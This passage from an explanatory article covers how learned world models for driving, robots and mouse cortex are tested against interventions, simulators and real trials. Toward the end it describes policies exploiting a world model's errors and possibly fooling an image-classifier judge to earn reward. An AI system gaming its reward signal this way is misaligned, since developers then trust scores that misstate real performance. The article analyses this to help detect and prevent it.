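The action-only model predicts that braking on an empty road causes a crash one time in ten and that driving straight at an obstacle is perfectly safe. The road-only model is right about the empty road but implies that braking makes no difference. Testing on held-out moments from the same log cannot reveal either error, because those moments all fall into the two rows that both models already fit.

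Statisticians separate the two questions in their notation. P(crash | brake) is the crash rate among the moments when drivers braked, which is 10% in this log. P(crash | do(brake)) is the rate if somebody imposed braking at every moment, whatever the road looked like. Since one moment in ten has an obstacle,

P(crash | do(brake)) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

P(crash | do(drive on)) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 10%

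In the log, braking looks more dangerous than driving on (10% against 0%). As an intervention, it is ten times safer.

Records of a few drivers failing to brake would help, but only if those drivers had no good reason to carry on. Suppose four drivers drove safely into an "obstacle" because they could see that it was a plastic bag, which the car's sensor could not recognize. A model fitted to those four cases would learn that driving into obstacles is safe. The log would now include cases without braking, but they would mislead because the drivers acted on information missing from the log.

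### Actions that nobody tried

The actions in a world model's training data usually come from careful drivers or skilled robot operators, who chose them to suit the situation. A new policy will sometimes take actions that these people rarely took.

In reinforcement learning, the field in which programs learn to act from rewards, researchers call this problem off-policy evaluation. They want to know how well a new policy π would do, but their data come from another policy β. One standard method gives each recorded outcome the weight

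w = π(a | s) / β(a | s)

where π(a | s) and β(a | s) are the probabilities that the two policies choose action *a* in situation *s*. Outcomes of actions that the new policy prefers then count for more. The method requires β(a | s) to be above zero wherever π(a | s) is, which is the overlap condition. It also requires that the recorded situation *s* include whatever influenced both the choice and the outcome, which rules out the plastic bag.

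Suppose drivers met 100 obstacles and braked for all but two, where they drove on, and the new policy drives on half the time. Each of those two cases gets a weight of 0.5/0.02 = 25, so one more or one fewer crash in those two cases changes the estimated crash rate by 25 percentage points. If no driver had driven on, the weight would be undefined because it would require dividing by zero. The weights multiply over an episode, so if the new policy is twice as likely as the drivers to take each of ten successive actions, the episode's weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

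A world model needs no such weights, because it can generate a next image for any action. This is an advantage because a two-armed robot whose actions consist of 14 numbers will almost never repeat one exactly, so any evaluator has to generalise from similar actions. But where there is too little overlap, the weighting method fails visibly, while the world model still produces a video that may look as good as any other.

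*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) measured the effect of such gaps using 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a crash. The team gave each world model an image from about half a second before the collision and the path the car actually followed. Vista and GEM, two existing models trained mostly on safe driving, generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of the scenes, respectively. Most often, the car in the generated video left the specified path, for example by slowing down or stopping. Drivers in ordinary training data do the same, so the models had reproduced those drivers' usual behavior instead of the action they were given.

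The team's own model, trained on accident videos as well as routine driving, generated the collision in 86% of the scenes. It generated a collision in only 8% of 50 crash-free clips from the same collection (the other two models did so in 2%), so it was not simply predicting crashes everywhere. It did have the advantage of training on other videos from that collection. The test also covers rare outcomes more than untried actions, because each clip follows the path the driver took and can't show what would have happened if the driver had swerved.

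A second experiment came closer to testing a choice between actions. The team pulled a pedestrian dummy across the path of a van in six trials, and used each model to compare driving on with braking at ten moments per trial. The human driver's action counted as the correct choice. While the dummy was crossing, the new model favoured braking every time and Vista only 30% of the time. Before the crossing, Vista was always correct, and the new model favoured braking too early in 3 of 30 cases. Nobody drove the van into the dummy, so the outcome of not braking is still an assumption, though a safe one in this case.

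Accident videos fill some of the gaps in the data. *ReSim* (2025) also attributes driving models' failure to show collisions to a lack of non-expert actions, so it adds simulated drives with randomly chosen steering and speed. Random choices also solve the plastic-bag problem, because they do not depend on anything the driver can see. Driving this way on a public road would be reckless, so the outcomes have to come from a simulator, which may itself be wrong.

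### Switching off part of a brain

Neuroscientists can impose some of the missing actions. In optogenetics, they give chosen cells light-sensitive ion channels and switch the cells on or off with light. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) used such experiments to test networks fitted only to undisturbed activity.

They begin with a case in which observation alone cannot succeed. Two brain areas, A and B, are always either both active or both silent. In one possible circuit, an outside input activates A with probability p₀, and A activates B. In the other, each area has its own input, which arrives with probability

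p₁ = 1 − √(1 − p₀)

and either input activates both areas. The probability that at least one input arrives is 2p₁ − p₁², which equals p₀, so the two circuits produce identical records forever. If p₀ is 0.5, p₁ is about 0.29. When an experimenter silences B, A is still active half the time in the first circuit but only 29% of the time in the second.

The team then built two simulated circuits of this kind, each with 500 spiking neurons. Both gave nearly the same activity when left alone, but only one had connections from B back to A. The team recorded 2,000 trials from each circuit and used half of them to fit new networks, inferring the connections from the recorded activity. One was a generic recurrent network, the most common type for this purpose, in which any unit can excite or inhibit any other. The other had four biological features: its neurons fired spikes, each neuron was either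 excitatory or inhibitory in all its connections (a rule called Dale's law), inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area, and the fitting favoured sparse connections between areas.

The table shows the mismatch (lower is better) between fitted and original activity in area A, first for the circuit without feedback and then for the circuit with feedback.

| Fitted network | Left alone | Light on area B |
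|---|---|---|
| All four features | 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.25 / 0.28 |
| Without spikes | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.19 / 0.46 |
| Without sparse connections | 0.20 / 0.19 | 1.37 / 0.19 |
| Without local inhibition | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.54 / 1.19 |
| Without Dale's law | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.86 / 2.21 |
| Generic | 0.16 / 0.17 | 1.15 / 1.22 |

The generic network fits best when the circuit is undisturbed, but is among the worst under light. When the team silenced B in it, every trial became a "hit", meaning that area A responded, although the real hit rate did not change in one circuit and changed by about three percentage points in the other. Its average error in predicting the change in hit rate when B was switched on or off was 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the biological network. Some of the values under light are very uncertain (the 1.37 has a margin of ±1.42), and the team found no significant benefit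 from spikes or sparse connections. Dale's law and local inhibition accounted for most of the improvement.

Experimenters usually silence an area by using light to excite its inhibitory cells. In the generic network, a unit representing an inhibitory cell in B may have learned to excite its neighbours, or to act directly on A. These mistakes can cancel out in ordinary activity, but the light drives those units specifically, so the network gets the light's first effect wrong.

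The benefit was much smaller in real mice. The animals had learned to lick for water if they felt a touch on a whisker and then heard a tone. The team fitted networks of 1,500 neurons to recordings from six areas of cortex, then predicted how silencing one area at a time would change the chance of a lick. The average error was 16 percentage points for the biological network and 21 for the generic one, although the generic network had again fitted the undisturbed recordings better. The biological network predicted the effect accurately for three areas and underestimated it for the other three.

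Even this five-point difference may overstate the biological network's advantage. The team did not use the light experiments to fit the connections, but it chose the strength of the simulated light that made its own model best match the recorded licking. The strength is therefore a free parameter calibrated on the test data. It would also help to know the error of a null model, such as a rule that silencing never changes anything. The simulated circuits are better evidence for the general point, because the generic network's error is so large there.

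### Pictures designed by a model

Other experiments change what an animal sees instead of changing its brain. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a large network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos. They then kept the shared core of the network fixed and fitted the rest to new mice, again using only natural videos. The resulting models also predicted responses to kinds of stimuli absent from the training data, including drifting stripes, flashing dots and moving noise. For models fitted with 16 minutes of video from a new mouse, the median correlation between predicted and measured responses to the stripes was above 0.55, where 1 is the highest value that noise in the recordings allows. For the 11% of neurons most selective for orientation according to the model,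 the predicted and measured preferred orientations typically differed by 4 degrees.

The driving log's main problem does not arise here. The experimenters chose every video, so nothing in the mouse influenced which one it saw, and the training data already consist of interventions on the input. What remains uncertain is whether the model extends to new kinds of picture. (The model also takes in the mouse's running speed and pupil size, which the experimenters only observed, so its predictions about those are less secure.)

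Wang and colleagues picked the new stimuli themselves. The test is harder to pass when the stimuli are generated using the model, because an optimiser searches millions of possibilities for the most extreme prediction. Neuroscientists introduced this method, the "inception loop", in 2019. They used a fitted network to design the image it predicted would excite a given neuron most, then showed the image to the living mouse and measured that neuron's response. Most neurons responded more strongly to these images than to the best striped patches, the classic stimulus for this part of the brain.

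In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) extended the loop from one image per neuron to a varied set. On the first day, they showed each mouse 5,100 natural images. Overnight, they trained networks on the responses and designed 20 more images for each chosen neuron. They made these images as different from one another as possible while keeping each one's predicted response at or above 85% of the neuron's predicted maximum. Of the 41 million natural image patches they screened, only 0.006%, or about one in 17,000, had a predicted response that high.

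The next day the team showed the designed images to the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the responses averaged 75% of the response to the single best image. The median correlation between predicted and observed responses was 0.75. Control images whose pixels differed from the best image by as much as the designed images' did produced much weaker responses. The test is fairly severe, because a model that only predicted similar responses to similar images would have failed it.

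Some of the shortfall from 85% to 75% is to be expected, because an optimiser picks the images with the highest predictions, and those predictions tend to be too high. Similarly, when a developer searches a world model for the best policy, the search can find actions that succeed in the model only because the model is wrong about them.

### Robot actions from the wrong task

World models for robots rarely get a test of this kind on real hardware, because every untried action needs a real trial. In *WorldSimProbe*, Co, Hu and colleagues (2026) used physics simulators as the reference instead. A simulator can replay any sequence of actions from the same starting point, so it can supply the outcomes of the untried actions. The results therefore show only how well a world model imitates a simulator, not a real robot. The team trained six openly available world models on each of three simulators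 and tested them on more than 18,000 cases.

The actions came from several sources. Expert controls were successful demonstrations of the task shown in the scene. Early-policy controls came from a robot policy after only a tenth of its training, so they included clumsy and failed attempts. Cross-action controls were the movements for one task replayed in the scene of another, as if a robot facing a stack of blocks made the motions for handing over a microphone.

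All six models scored 11 to 16 points higher, on a 100-point scale of agreement in the arm's motion, with actions from the fully trained policy than with actions from the early one. With actions from other tasks, agreement generally fell as the movements became less typical of the scene. This would be expected if the models partly predict the motion from the scene rather than from the actions, as Vista and GEM seem to do with traffic.

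The world models also underestimated the effect of small changes. In one block-stacking task, the team increasingly distorted the robot's actions until it no longer succeeded. This took a distortion of 0.05 in the simulator, 0.374 in the better of the two world models, and 1.78 in the other, about 36 times the simulator's value. A developer who relied on the second model would have approved very imprecise control.

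One test checks for something close to the faulty cup rule, by which a cup moves even if the gripper never touches it. Co and colleagues replayed the arm's movements from a successful grasp but kept the gripper open, so the object should have stayed where it was. On average, the models passed only 38.6% of these cases, compared with 75% when the only change was an extra object in the scene. Some failures have another cause, since a video also fails if the arm hardly moves, but the difference suggests that an approaching arm is often enough to make the object move in the video.

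Evaluators can have the same weaknesses as the models they evaluate. Three people rated how well 750 generated videos followed the actions, viewing each one beside the simulator's video. An automated judge, a fairly small vision-language model, received 12 frames from each video and a specification of the action. Of the 500 videos with early-policy or cross-action controls, the judge decided that the robot had followed the action in 91.7%, while the human raters decided that it had in 42.2%.

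The judge agreed with humans on 45% of these videos. Passing a random 91.7% of them would have produced about 43% agreement, so the judge's verdicts contained almost no information. Agreement was 88.3% on expert controls, but a judge that passes nearly every video will do well wherever most videos are good. The human pass rate of 42.2% is also uncertain, because the paper defines a pass as a rating of at least 3 out of 5 in one place and above 3 in another. A 3 means that the robot moved correctly but its surroundings did not respond as they should, so if the stricter mark was used, 42.2% would understate how often the robot followed its instructions.

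Another common check did no better. It uses a second network to infer the robot's actions from the video and compares them with the real ones. Even on the simulator's own videos, which are correct by definition, its error was about three times as large for early-policy controls as for expert ones, and more than five times as large for cross-action controls. Comparing the arm's motion directly with the simulator's worked much better, with a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human ratings on unfamiliar actions. But that method needs a reference video, which developers lack when they test a new policy on a real robot.

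### Choosing the interventions

A model that predicts the effects of one kind of intervention well may predict those of another poorly. In one of the three simulators, the world model that best followed actions from other tasks scored 64 on that test and 53 on keeping untouched objects unchanged, while another model scored 51 and 70. The mouse model of Wang and colleagues cannot predict at all what happens when an experimenter silences a neuron, however well it predicts responses to new pictures. Each recorded neuron is a separate output of the shared core, so deleting one from the model changes nothing in the others.

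The choice should therefore start from the intended use. A laboratory that wants to predict the effect of light on inhibitory cells needs tests with light on inhibitory cells. Sourmpis and colleagues suspect that spikes, which hardly mattered in their tests, may matter when stimulation must be precisely timed. A robotics team can run its new policy in the world model and look for combinations of situations and actions that are rare in the training data. It should try those on the robot first.

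The tests should include interventions that ought to have no effect, such as closing in on an object with an open gripper or silencing a brain area that sends nothing back. Without them, a model that predicts a large effect for every intervention could score well. The interventions should also vary in size, since a model may respond correctly to a large change and miss a small one, or the reverse.

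Nobody can try every combination of interventions. There are six ways to silence one of six brain areas and 15 ways to silence two, and a robot's possible movements are practically unlimited. The most useful interventions are those for which plausible models make different predictions. The two driving models make the same predictions for every moment in the log but different ones for both of the missing rows. Braking on an empty road is an easy test that would rule out the action-only model. Driving on towards an obstacle, with a foam dummy in place of a pedestrian, would rule out both models.

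## Learned world models as test grounds for robots and vehicles

A new policy makes a long series of interventions, each of which changes what the robot or car sees next and therefore what the policy does next. Developers can't list all the important combinations of actions in advance, so they run the policy inside a learned world model and count how often it succeeds.

### How a policy gets its score

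To test, for example, a policy that should put a banana in a basket, the developer gives it the instruction and a photograph of a real table. The policy outputs actions, the world model generates the resulting images, and this repeats for a set number of steps. A judge, usually a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images), then checks whether the banana ended up in the basket. The policy's simulated success rate is the share of videos that pass, over many starting photographs.

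Errors can enter at every step. A photograph doesn't show how heavy a banana is or how easily a basket slides, so the world model can only estimate these properties. The starting scenes may also be too similar to the world model's training data. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, drew the 20 starting arrangements for each task from the same range as that data, so their results are weak evidence about unfamiliar arrangements.

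An action may have little effect on the video a world model generates. *GigaWorld-1* tested several ways of feeding actions into the same video generator and scored how closely the generated arm followed the recorded path. The score was 0.158 with no action input and 0.162 when the action entered through cross-attention, a common way of feeding text prompts to such models. Drawing the intended movement as an image and attaching it to the frames raised the score to 0.353.

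A world model may simulate a robot arm's motion correctly but get the objects wrong, which matters because success in most tasks depends on contact with objects. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their model generally reproduced the arm's motion but sometimes made an orange disappear or turned one object into another. They suspect that their training videos contain far fewer frames of contact than of free movement.

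These errors grow as the model keeps generating video. The GigaWorld-1 team compared generated and real videos over 40 seconds using PSNR, a measure in decibels of how closely pixels match. One widely used generator fell from 14.1 in the first eight seconds to 6.9 in the last eight. Another, to which the team had added a memory of earlier frames, fell only from 19.8 to 17.4. The policy also reacts to the errors. If the gripper drifts two centimetres left in the video, the policy corrects for a drift that would not have happened on the real robot.

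The judge makes mistakes too. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports a check of one judge on 48 real episodes, half of them successes. The judge got six wrong, and all six were failures that it called successes. So it passed a quarter of the 24 failures (with so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 47%). If *s* is a policy's real success rate and *f* the share of failures that the judge passes, the measured rate is

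s + f(1 − s)

If the judge counts a quarter of failures as successes (*f* = 0.25), a policy that succeeds 20% of the time scores 40%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 85%, even in a perfect world model. Such a judge inflates the scores of weak policies most. Other judges err in the opposite direction, by missing successes. GPT-4o, which Quevedo and colleagues used, recognised only 81% of the successes in one set of real-robot videos but passed few failures.

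*World-Gymnast* (2026) takes five verdicts on each video and uses the majority verdict. This reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time. Checks on real videos may also overestimate a judge's accuracy, because real videos don't contain the physical errors that can appear in generated ones, such as a banana melting into a basket.

### Measures of agreement

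Researchers then compare the simulated success rates Sᵢ of several policies with their real success rates Rᵢ.

| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, *r* | How closely the points (Rᵢ, Sᵢ) follow a straight line | A constant error, or a compressed scale |
| Spearman rank correlation, ρ | Pearson correlation of the two rankings | The size of the differences |
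| Mean absolute gap | Average of \|Sᵢ − Rᵢ\| | Whether the errors change the order |
| False clearance risk | P(real failure given a simulated pass) | Real successes that fail in the simulation |

The last measure takes its name from *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that control smart homes. Some robotics papers, including *WorldEval* (2025), also report the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure finds the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these maximums across all policies. Swapping a good policy with a bad one therefore raises the measure much more than swapping two nearly equal ones.

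If five policies succeed 35, 45, 55, 65 and 75 percent of the time in the real world, and a simulator predicts 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, the Pearson and rank correlations are both 1. Yet the simulator overestimates every policy's success rate by 15 points.

| Decision | According to the simulator | In reality | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best policy | E | E | Yes |
| Drop the two weakest | A and B | A and B | Yes |
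| Estimate how much E improves on D | 10 points | 10 points | Yes |
| Approve every policy that reaches 70% | C, D and E | E | No |
| Replace an older machine known to succeed 80% of the time | Yes, with E | No | No |
| Predict E's failures in 1,000 tasks | 100 | 250 | No |

The simulator's results are still reliable for decisions that only compare the simulated policies with one another, but not for those that involve a number from outside the simulator. Calculating the false clearance risk, the share of simulated passes that are real failures, would have revealed the problem. It must be at least 17% for E (15 of every 90 simulated passes) and at least 30% for A (15 of every 50).

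False clearance risk has its own weakness when failures are rare, as in driving, because it can be low even for a simulator that misses every failure. Suppose a driving policy would crash in 20 of 1,000 difficult scenes. A world model that never generates a collision would clear the policy in all 1,000, for a false clearance risk of only 2%. The driving model Vista generated a collision in only 9% of the dashcam scenes that really ended in one, and its risk would be about 1.8% if it raised no false alarms. For vehicles, the share of real crashes that the simulator catches is therefore more informative.

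### What the published tests compared

Quevedo and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of household tasks in a hand-written physics simulator, as their reference. They first tested OpenVLA, a policy whose runs had supplied part of the world model's training data. Its success rates in the world model were 16 to 31 percentage points lower than in LIBERO across all four groups of tasks. They then added random noise to the policy's actions to make it perform worse. The three noisy versions succeeded 9%, 6% and 0% of the time in LIBERO, but 50%, 28% and 12% of the time in the world model.

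The team concluded that the world model preserves rankings, but this is true only within each experiment, not across the two. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the original policy succeeded about 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the world model, where the least noisy version succeeded 50% of the time. The standard errors are too large to be sure that the ranking reversed, but the original policy's lead of more than 50 points in LIBERO disappeared in the world model. This is probably because the world model, like the driving models, tends to predict usual outcomes for unusual actions.

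The same group later renamed its system WorldGym, and it has become a common test. For instance, *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* ran three policies on 17 WorldGym tasks in five world models and compared the results with published success rates from a real robot.

Wang and colleagues also compared their simulator with real robots. They ran four types of policy, each at several stages of training, from the same 20 starting arrangements in simulation and in reality. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, grasping a mug and sweeping up a pile. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly on all four tasks, though the simulated scores were slightly higher on every task except pushing the block. However, a policy that succeeds in ten of 20 trials has a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73% for its success rate. The team concludes only that a policy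 that is substantially better in the simulator is likely to be better in reality.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team ran a larger comparison in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team adapted the company's video generator, Veo, to robot actions, tested eight versions of its policies on five two-armed tasks, and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. It also edited the starting images to add new objects and backgrounds. The team reports that the simulator predicts which policies perform better in both ordinary and edited scenes, and which kinds of change reduce performance most.

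GigaWorld-1 introduces WMBench, a benchmark built from 2,989 real recordings of eight tasks. About half the recordings come from human operators and half from versions of a policy called GigaBrain. World models from more than 100 competing groups were given the same starting images, and human raters scored the resulting episodes from 0 to 3. The reported 324,000 rollouts are short segments. Each episode consists of 20 to 30 segments, so there were roughly 11,000 to 16,000 full episodes.

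These ratings show which automatic measures of video quality are worth using. Consistency of the main objects correlated at 0.88 with the human scores, but background consistency correlated at −0.45, because a frozen video has a perfectly stable background. The team also trained a judge that matched the human score exactly on 88% of videos and came within one level on 99%. However, an error of one level can reverse the verdict on the outcome, since a score of 2 means that the outcome was right and the video poor, while a score of 1 means that the outcome was wrong and the video good.

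GigaWorld-1's headline improvement of 14.9% needs similar care. It is the gain over one competing model in the average of six video measures, one of which correlates at only 0.11 with the human scores. The gain over the strongest competitor is 11.6%. In the direct comparison of success rates, which covers four tasks, GigaWorld-1 followed the real rates much more closely than entries from the competition, which often rated policies too highly.

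*DreamTrue* (2026) attributes such overrating to its baseline world model, which often showed a task as completed after the robot had missed the object. Further training on alternative actions cut the mean gap from 12.9 to 7.1 points. The improved model's rates were on average only 0.4 points too high, because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out across conditions. However, the test replayed fixed actions, so no policy could react to the generated images.

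| Test | Policies | Trials | Reference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quevedo and colleagues | One, plus three noisy versions | 32 per group of tasks for the original | LIBERO simulator | 16 to 31 points too low; noisy versions 12 to 41 too high |
| *DreamTrue* | Four, on three tasks at two difficulties | 240 action sequences | RoboTwin simulator | ρ = 0.94, gap 7.1 points |
| *ProWorld* | 12 combinations of policy and task | – | Real robot | *r* = 0.95, ρ = 0.94 |
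| Wang and colleagues | Four types at several stages, four tasks | 20 starts each | Real robot | Strong correlation, slightly too high |
| Gemini Robotics team | Eight versions, five tasks | More than 1,600 | Real robot | Predicts relative performance |
| *GigaWorld-1* | Versions of GigaBrain, four tasks | – | Real robot | Closer to real rates than competition entries |

### How much a high correlation shows

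A correlation depends on the policies as well as on the simulator. If the simulator's errors are independent of the true success rates, then roughly

r = σ_R / √(σ_R² + σ_E²)

where σ_R is the spread (standard deviation) of the true rates and σ_E that of the errors. Take errors of 5 points. If the policies range from hopeless to excellent, with a spread of 20 points, the correlation is 0.97. If they are all candidates for release, with a spread of 3 points, the same simulator gets 0.51.

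*RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953 with a physics simulator. The policies it tested were all snapshots of a single policy, saved every 250 passes through the training data until it stopped improving. Early snapshots usually fail and late ones usually succeed, so a world model can get a high correlation just by distinguishing early snapshots from late ones. Ranking the snapshots by training time, with no simulation, might do nearly as well.

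Pooling tasks can inflate a correlation even more. For example, policy A might succeed on 90, 50 and 10 percent of real attempts at an easy, a medium and a hard task, and policy B on 80, 40 and 0 percent. A simulator that swaps the two policies' results ranks them wrongly on every task, but the correlation between simulated and real results across the six policy-task combinations is still 0.95, because the simulator reproduces the differences in difficulty between tasks.

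ProWorld's correlation over 12 combinations of policy and task is also 0.95. That doesn't mean it makes the same mistake, and two other world models had correlations of only 0.33 and 0.67 on the same combinations. But a correlation within each task would be more informative for choosing between policies.

ProWorld also shows that simulated success rates can correlate strongly with real ones and still be far off in absolute terms. Adding recordings of failures to its training data raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95. But according to the fitted lines, it lowered the simulated success rate of a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time from 26% to 19%. That drop matters more for screening out bad policies than the change in correlation.

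### Checking a simulator against another simulator

The closest agreement so far comes from PrimeSim, a world model from November 2026. Davies, Ma and colleagues (*PrimeSim*, 2026) trained it on 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. To test it as an evaluator, they used eight policies of the same type, with success rates in LIBERO between 29.3% and 85.0%. They ran each policy from the same 300 starting states, once in LIBERO and once in PrimeSim.

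PrimeSim ranked all eight correctly, with a Pearson correlation of 0.99. The mean gap was 2.8 points and the largest 7.0. This is very good agreement, since two separate samples of 300 LIBERO trials would typically differ by about 3 points by chance alone. A perfect copy should do even better, because the starting states were the same. Matching success rates also don't show that the same attempts succeeded in both simulators. If 80% of attempts succeed in each, the outcomes could still differ on as many as 40% of attempts.

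The comparison model was another video generator, which the team says was fine-tuned on the same LIBERO tasks. Its correlations look good (Pearson 0.91, Spearman 0.90), but it scored the three strongest policies far too low.

| Success in LIBERO | Error of the comparison model | Success in the comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | −12.0 | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | −12.7 | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | −18.3 | 66.7% |

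The best policy ranked last of the three. A developer near the end of a project mostly compares strong policies, so accuracy matters most for these. PrimeSim ranked the three correctly, but they are only 3 points apart and its errors reached 7 points elsewhere, so the result may be partly luck. By the formula above, PrimeSim's correlation would be about 0.65 if its errors stayed the same size and all the candidates were as close together as these three.

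LIBERO is a useful reference because it has the exact position of every object, which leaves no doubt about which attempts succeeded, and because running 2,400 trials takes few resources. But it is itself a simulator, with simplified contact and friction, and a world model trained on its images can learn its mistakes. Those mistakes then count as accuracy when the model is compared with LIBERO. Developers turned to learned world models partly because hand-written simulators handle soft objects and messy contact poorly, and a comparison with LIBERO cannot show whether the learned ones do better. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence from policies running inside PrimeSim comes from simulation, and call this their most important gap.

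What such a chain supports depends on the missing link. If PrimeSim is within 3 points of LIBERO and LIBERO within 20 points of a real robot, then PrimeSim is within 23 points of the real robot. If nobody knows the second number, the first sets no limit. Correlations chain even less well. For three sets of success rates for the same policies,

r₁₃ ≥ r₁₂ · r₂₃ − √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²))

If PrimeSim correlates with LIBERO at 0.99 and LIBERO correlates with the real robot at 0.7, PrimeSim must correlate with the real robot at 0.59 or more. But if both correlations are 0.7, PrimeSim's correlation with the real robot could be zero.

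Testing a world model against a simulator is still a sensible first step. A model that can't reproduce LIBERO's simple physics is unlikely to reproduce the physics of a real kitchen, and researchers can compare dozens of designs this way before they use a robot. But these tests are not enough to justify approving a policy for real use.

### From one step to a whole episode

Developers train most world models to predict a short stretch of video. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how far small errors of this kind can carry a long episode off course. It assumes that

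- the state contains everything that affects the future;
- the real world and the model have the same starting states and rewards, and the same policy runs in both;
- each reward lies between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γᵗ, where the discount γ is below 1;
- for every state and action, the model's probabilities for the next state are within ε of the real ones in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event.

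The policy's value *V*, its expected total of discounted rewards, then satisfies

|V_real − V_model| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

If γ is 0.99, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. With a one-step error ε of 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. The lemma therefore doesn't rule out an error of nearly the full range of values, even for a model that is almost perfect at each step.

At each step, the model and the real world diverge with probability at most 0.01. After they diverge, the remaining rewards can differ by at most 100 in total. Summing over all future steps, with discount factor γ, gives a bound of 0.01 × 100 × (γ + γ² + …) = 0.01 × 100 × 99 = 99.

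That sum is too large because it keeps counting first divergences between the model and the real world after one has already happened. Correcting for this roughly halves the bound, to 49.75. The error in the policy's value reaches this bound in a simple case where a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step until it drops a tray, which has a 1% chance of happening at each step. A world model that never shows a drop has a one-step error of exactly 0.01. It gives the policy a value of 100, while the real value is 1/(1 − 0.99²), or 50.25.

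By the same argument, the error in the success rate is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ for an episode of fixed length *T*. World-Gymnast's episodes last up to 40 steps, so an error of 1% per step could shift the success rate by up to 33 percentage points. To guarantee a shift of less than 5 points, the one-step error would have to be below about 0.13%.

The lemma can't be applied directly to a video model, because an image is not a complete state, a fallible judge replaces the reward, and developers measure the average error on recorded actions, not the largest error over all possible ones. The error in the success rate may also be much smaller than the bound, since many prediction errors, such as a wrong shade of tablecloth, don't affect the outcome. PrimeSim's small gaps are an example. The lemma's practical lesson is that accurate short predictions don't guarantee an accurate success rate, so developers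 have to measure the success rate itself.

### When a policy trains inside the model

The lemma compares the two worlds for one given policy. But choosing a policy by its simulated score is likely to overrate the winner, the same problem as with the images designed for mice. Suppose 100 policies all actually succeed 50% of the time, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. The top policy will appear to succeed about 62% of the time. Training a policy inside the model searches far more thoroughly, and can steer the policy towards situations the model gets wrong.

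Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, gave the classic demonstration that policies can exploit a learned model's mistakes. They trained policies inside a learned model of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, and scored them by the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Some policies learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. When the model's predictions had very little randomness, the policy survived 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the actual game, slightly fewer than a player who moved at random. With more randomness, the scores were 918 in the model and 1,092 in the game. Randomness makes a model's mistakes less predictable and therefore harder to exploit, but too much made the simulated game so hard that the policies learned less.

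Davies and colleagues looked for a similar gap in PrimeSim. They trained a policy inside it for 200 updates with GRPO, a method that makes several attempts at a task and reinforces the better ones. The policy's success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, while PrimeSim's own estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%. These gains are almost the same, at 11.5 and 11.8 points. If the policy had been exploiting PrimeSim's errors, the estimate should have pulled ahead of the success rate in LIBERO.

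This is good evidence that a short training run can be safe, at least with LIBERO as the reference. Longer training gives a policy more time to find errors in the model, and the team deliberately kept the run short. A policy could also learn to fool the judge, an image classifier that counted an attempt as a success if any single frame looked successful. If such a classifier wrongly passed one frame in 1,000, independently each time, 18% of failed attempts lasting 200 frames would earn a reward. Developers can guard against this by periodically testing the policy outside the model and stopping training when the success rates inside and outside it diverge.

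World-Gymnast also trains policies inside a world model, WorldGym, and then tests them on real robot arms. This design is stronger because the final evaluation uses neither the world model nor its judge.

For vehicles, the obvious danger is a world model that rarely generates collisions. A driving policy trained in one could learn that following too closely shortens the trip and has no drawback.

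Wang and colleagues avoided this kind of search by having people operate the simulated robot by hand, since a person trying to grasp a mug in the normal way has little reason to hunt for flaws in the simulator. They trained policies on 100 of these demonstrations per task and compared them with policies trained on 100 real ones. One type of policy scored 87.9% with simulated data and 90.3% with real data, and another scored 76.2% and 73.6%. A third, π₀.₅, scored only 73.1% with simulated data and 88.8% with real data, though the team calls the two kinds of data comparable.

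### Judging a world model by its decisions

Since the same simulator can be right for one decision and wrong for another, one proposal is to evaluate world models by the decisions they support, instead of by how their videos look or by a single correlation. The evaluator first names the decision and the options, then lets the simulator decide, and finally measures what that choice costs in reality. When the decision is which of several policies to use, the cost is the regret:

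regret = (real success rate of the best policy) − (real success rate of the chosen one)

This sometimes changes the assessment of a simulator. Among the three strongest policies in the PrimeSim study, a developer relying on the comparison model would choose the one that succeeds 82% of the time in LIBERO instead of the one that succeeds 85%, losing only 3 points even though the model's errors are 12 to 18 points. But a developer who planned to release any policy that reached 75% would have rejected all three based on the model's estimates. A developer who followed the averages of Quevedo and colleagues would choose the noisy version of OpenVLA over the original and lose more than 50 points.

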